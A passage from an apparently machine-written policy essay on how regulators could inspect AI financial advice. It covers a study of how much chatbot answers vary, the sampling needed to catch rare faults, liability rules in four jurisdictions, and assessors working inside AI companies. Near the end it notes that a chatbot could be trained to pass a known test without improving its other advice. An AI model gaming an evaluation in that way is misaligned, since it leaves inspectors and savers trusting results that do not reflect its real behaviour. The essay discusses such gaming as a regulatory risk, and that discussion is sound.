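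Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings, and *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) stresses that the company had dealt with the matter years before. The process was also slow, since the SEC's order came seven years after the statements began and more than three years after they stopped.

The case suggests that inspectors can find faults that clients have almost no chance of finding. Inspectors of a robo-adviser can also examine the company's records of why it chose a rule.

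### Inspecting a chatbot

Inspectors have to ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers, because it has no single rule about cash that they can read. The answers change from one attempt to the next.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, measured how much AI shopping advice changes. In September 2026 they took 117 questions written by real users about physical products, such as which phone to buy. They put each question three times to the public versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to the versions programmers use through an API (a connection for software), and to Google Search, which sometimes answers with an AI Overview, and collected 1,536 answers.

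To compare two answers, the researchers divided the number of products that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If two answers each recommend three phones and share one, the overlap is 20%. Repeating a question to ChatGPT gave an average overlap of 18%, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted different names for the same product as different products.

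An inspector who asks once can therefore easily miss a fault. Suppose a chatbot recommends an expensive index fund in 5% of its answers to a certain question. If a million savers ask, 50,000 of them get bad advice. The chance that an inspector sees the fault at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

If a fault appears in 5% of answers, an inspector who makes three attempts has only a 14% chance of seeing it. The inspector needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance, or about 300 if the fault appears in 1% of answers. Estimating how common the fault is takes more attempts. With 1,000, an inspector could narrow a true rate of 5% to a range of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

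Inspectors also need to see what clients see. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the public chatbot and the API within a fraction of a second of each other. On average, the chatbot and API versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of the websites they cited, and those of Gemini shared 15%. The models behind them may have differed, so the researchers can't say what caused the gap. But an inspector who tests only the API, because it is much easier to question automatically, may be testing a different product from the one the saver uses.

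The chatbots also differed in how they presented their advice. ChatGPT used the language of personal preference ("my pick") in 79% of answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An inspector who recorded only product names would miss this difference.

The audit didn't cover financial products or grade whether the recommendations were good. It also used chatbots without logging in or giving them any history. Many savers have accounts with months of past conversations, so an inspector would have to imitate those accounts too. Fund fees are easier to grade automatically than camera phones, which would help financial inspectors.

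### Who is liable for AI advice

Legal duties mostly depend on who gives the advice, not on whether software produced it. A licensed firm that uses an AI adviser remains responsible for the recommendations. A general-purpose chatbot usually comes from a company with no financial licence, and its users have much less protection.

In the United Kingdom, firms need authorisation from the FCA to advise on investments, and their personal recommendations must suit the client. Dissatisfied clients can complain to an ombudsman. Since April 2026, authorised firms can also offer "targeted support", in which they suggest an option to people in similar circumstances without fully assessing each person. These rules do not give users of general-purpose chatbots a formal complaint route.

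In the United States, registered investment advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty whether they use people or software, and brokers must act in a retail client's best interest when they recommend a product. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in predictive software but withdrew it in 2025. Whether these duties apply to general-purpose chatbots is less clear. The law on investment advisers exempts publishers of impersonal advice, such as newsletters, but that exemption probably doesn't cover a chatbot that tailors its answer to someone's age, savings and debts.

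European Union rules also require licensed firms to check that personal investment advice is suitable, including when they automate it. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, but its list doesn't include investment advice. New product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software but compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money lost on a bad fund. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data, and address systemic risks, including risks to consumers who buy online.

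Canada has the strictest rule of the four on human involvement. The Ontario Securities Commission explains that firms there cannot give recommendations without human oversight, whatever technology they use. This means the client is not the only person checking the advice, because an expert checks it too. That may do little good if the expert has to approve a hundred portfolios in a morning, and the rule doesn't cover a chatbot whose developer isn't a registered firm.

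A licensed firm may have to compensate a saver who follows its bad advice. If the same words come from a general-purpose chatbot, the saver will probably bear the loss, unless a court finds that the developer broke consumer law or gave advice without a licence.

### Assessors inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let some outsiders see more than their public products. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would get access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners working inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

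The assessors examine the safety of AI systems, but similar access could also help oversee financial advice. The evidence against Schwab included what the company knew and how it profited, which nobody could have learned by questioning its robo-adviser. Someone with access inside an AI company could check whether a sponsor's payments affect how developers train a chatbot, or whether a new model became more popular with users as its advice got worse.

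However, the arrangements are voluntary, so an AI company that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners for that reason.

### Cost, capture and delay

Inspection is expensive, and it costs small firms more per user. If running and grading each answer costs $1, asking an AI adviser 500 questions 1,000 times each costs $500,000. That is five cents per user for a chatbot with ten million users, but $50 per client for a small robo-adviser with 10,000 clients. The fixed costs of fiduciary duty seem to have closed brokerage firms in the same way. Regulators could reduce the problem by testing small firms less often or by paying for the tests themselves. Robo-advisers that follow fixed rules should also need far fewer repetitions.

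Inspectors may also become too close to the companies they inspect, which economists call "capture". An inspector who depends on a developer for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing and paying the inspectors and publishing the results. Developers could also train a chatbot to pass a known test without improving its other advice, so inspectors need questions that developers have not seen.

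Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for chatbots than for robo-advisers. Developers replace their models every few months, so a regulator that takes seven years to act would be punishing a company for a model that nobody uses any more. A large penalty can still deter future misconduct. The annuity market changed after the US government merely proposed a fiduciary rule, which suggests that firms adapt before enforcement starts if they expect it. But to protect current clients, regulators would have to test each major update around the time of its release.

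Advice that falls outside any licence is the hardest gap to close. If every chatbot that answers questions about money needed a full financial licence, developers might block those questions. That would hurt people with small savings, who often can't afford another adviser. Chatbots' advice to such people was mostly sound in the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues. A narrower rule could let general-purpose chatbots keep answering, give inspectors the right to test them the way clients use them, and make developers liable for harmful faults they don't fix after an inspector reports them. The rule would not compensate the saver who was sent to the expensive fund before the inspection, but later savers would not have to notice the fee themselves.
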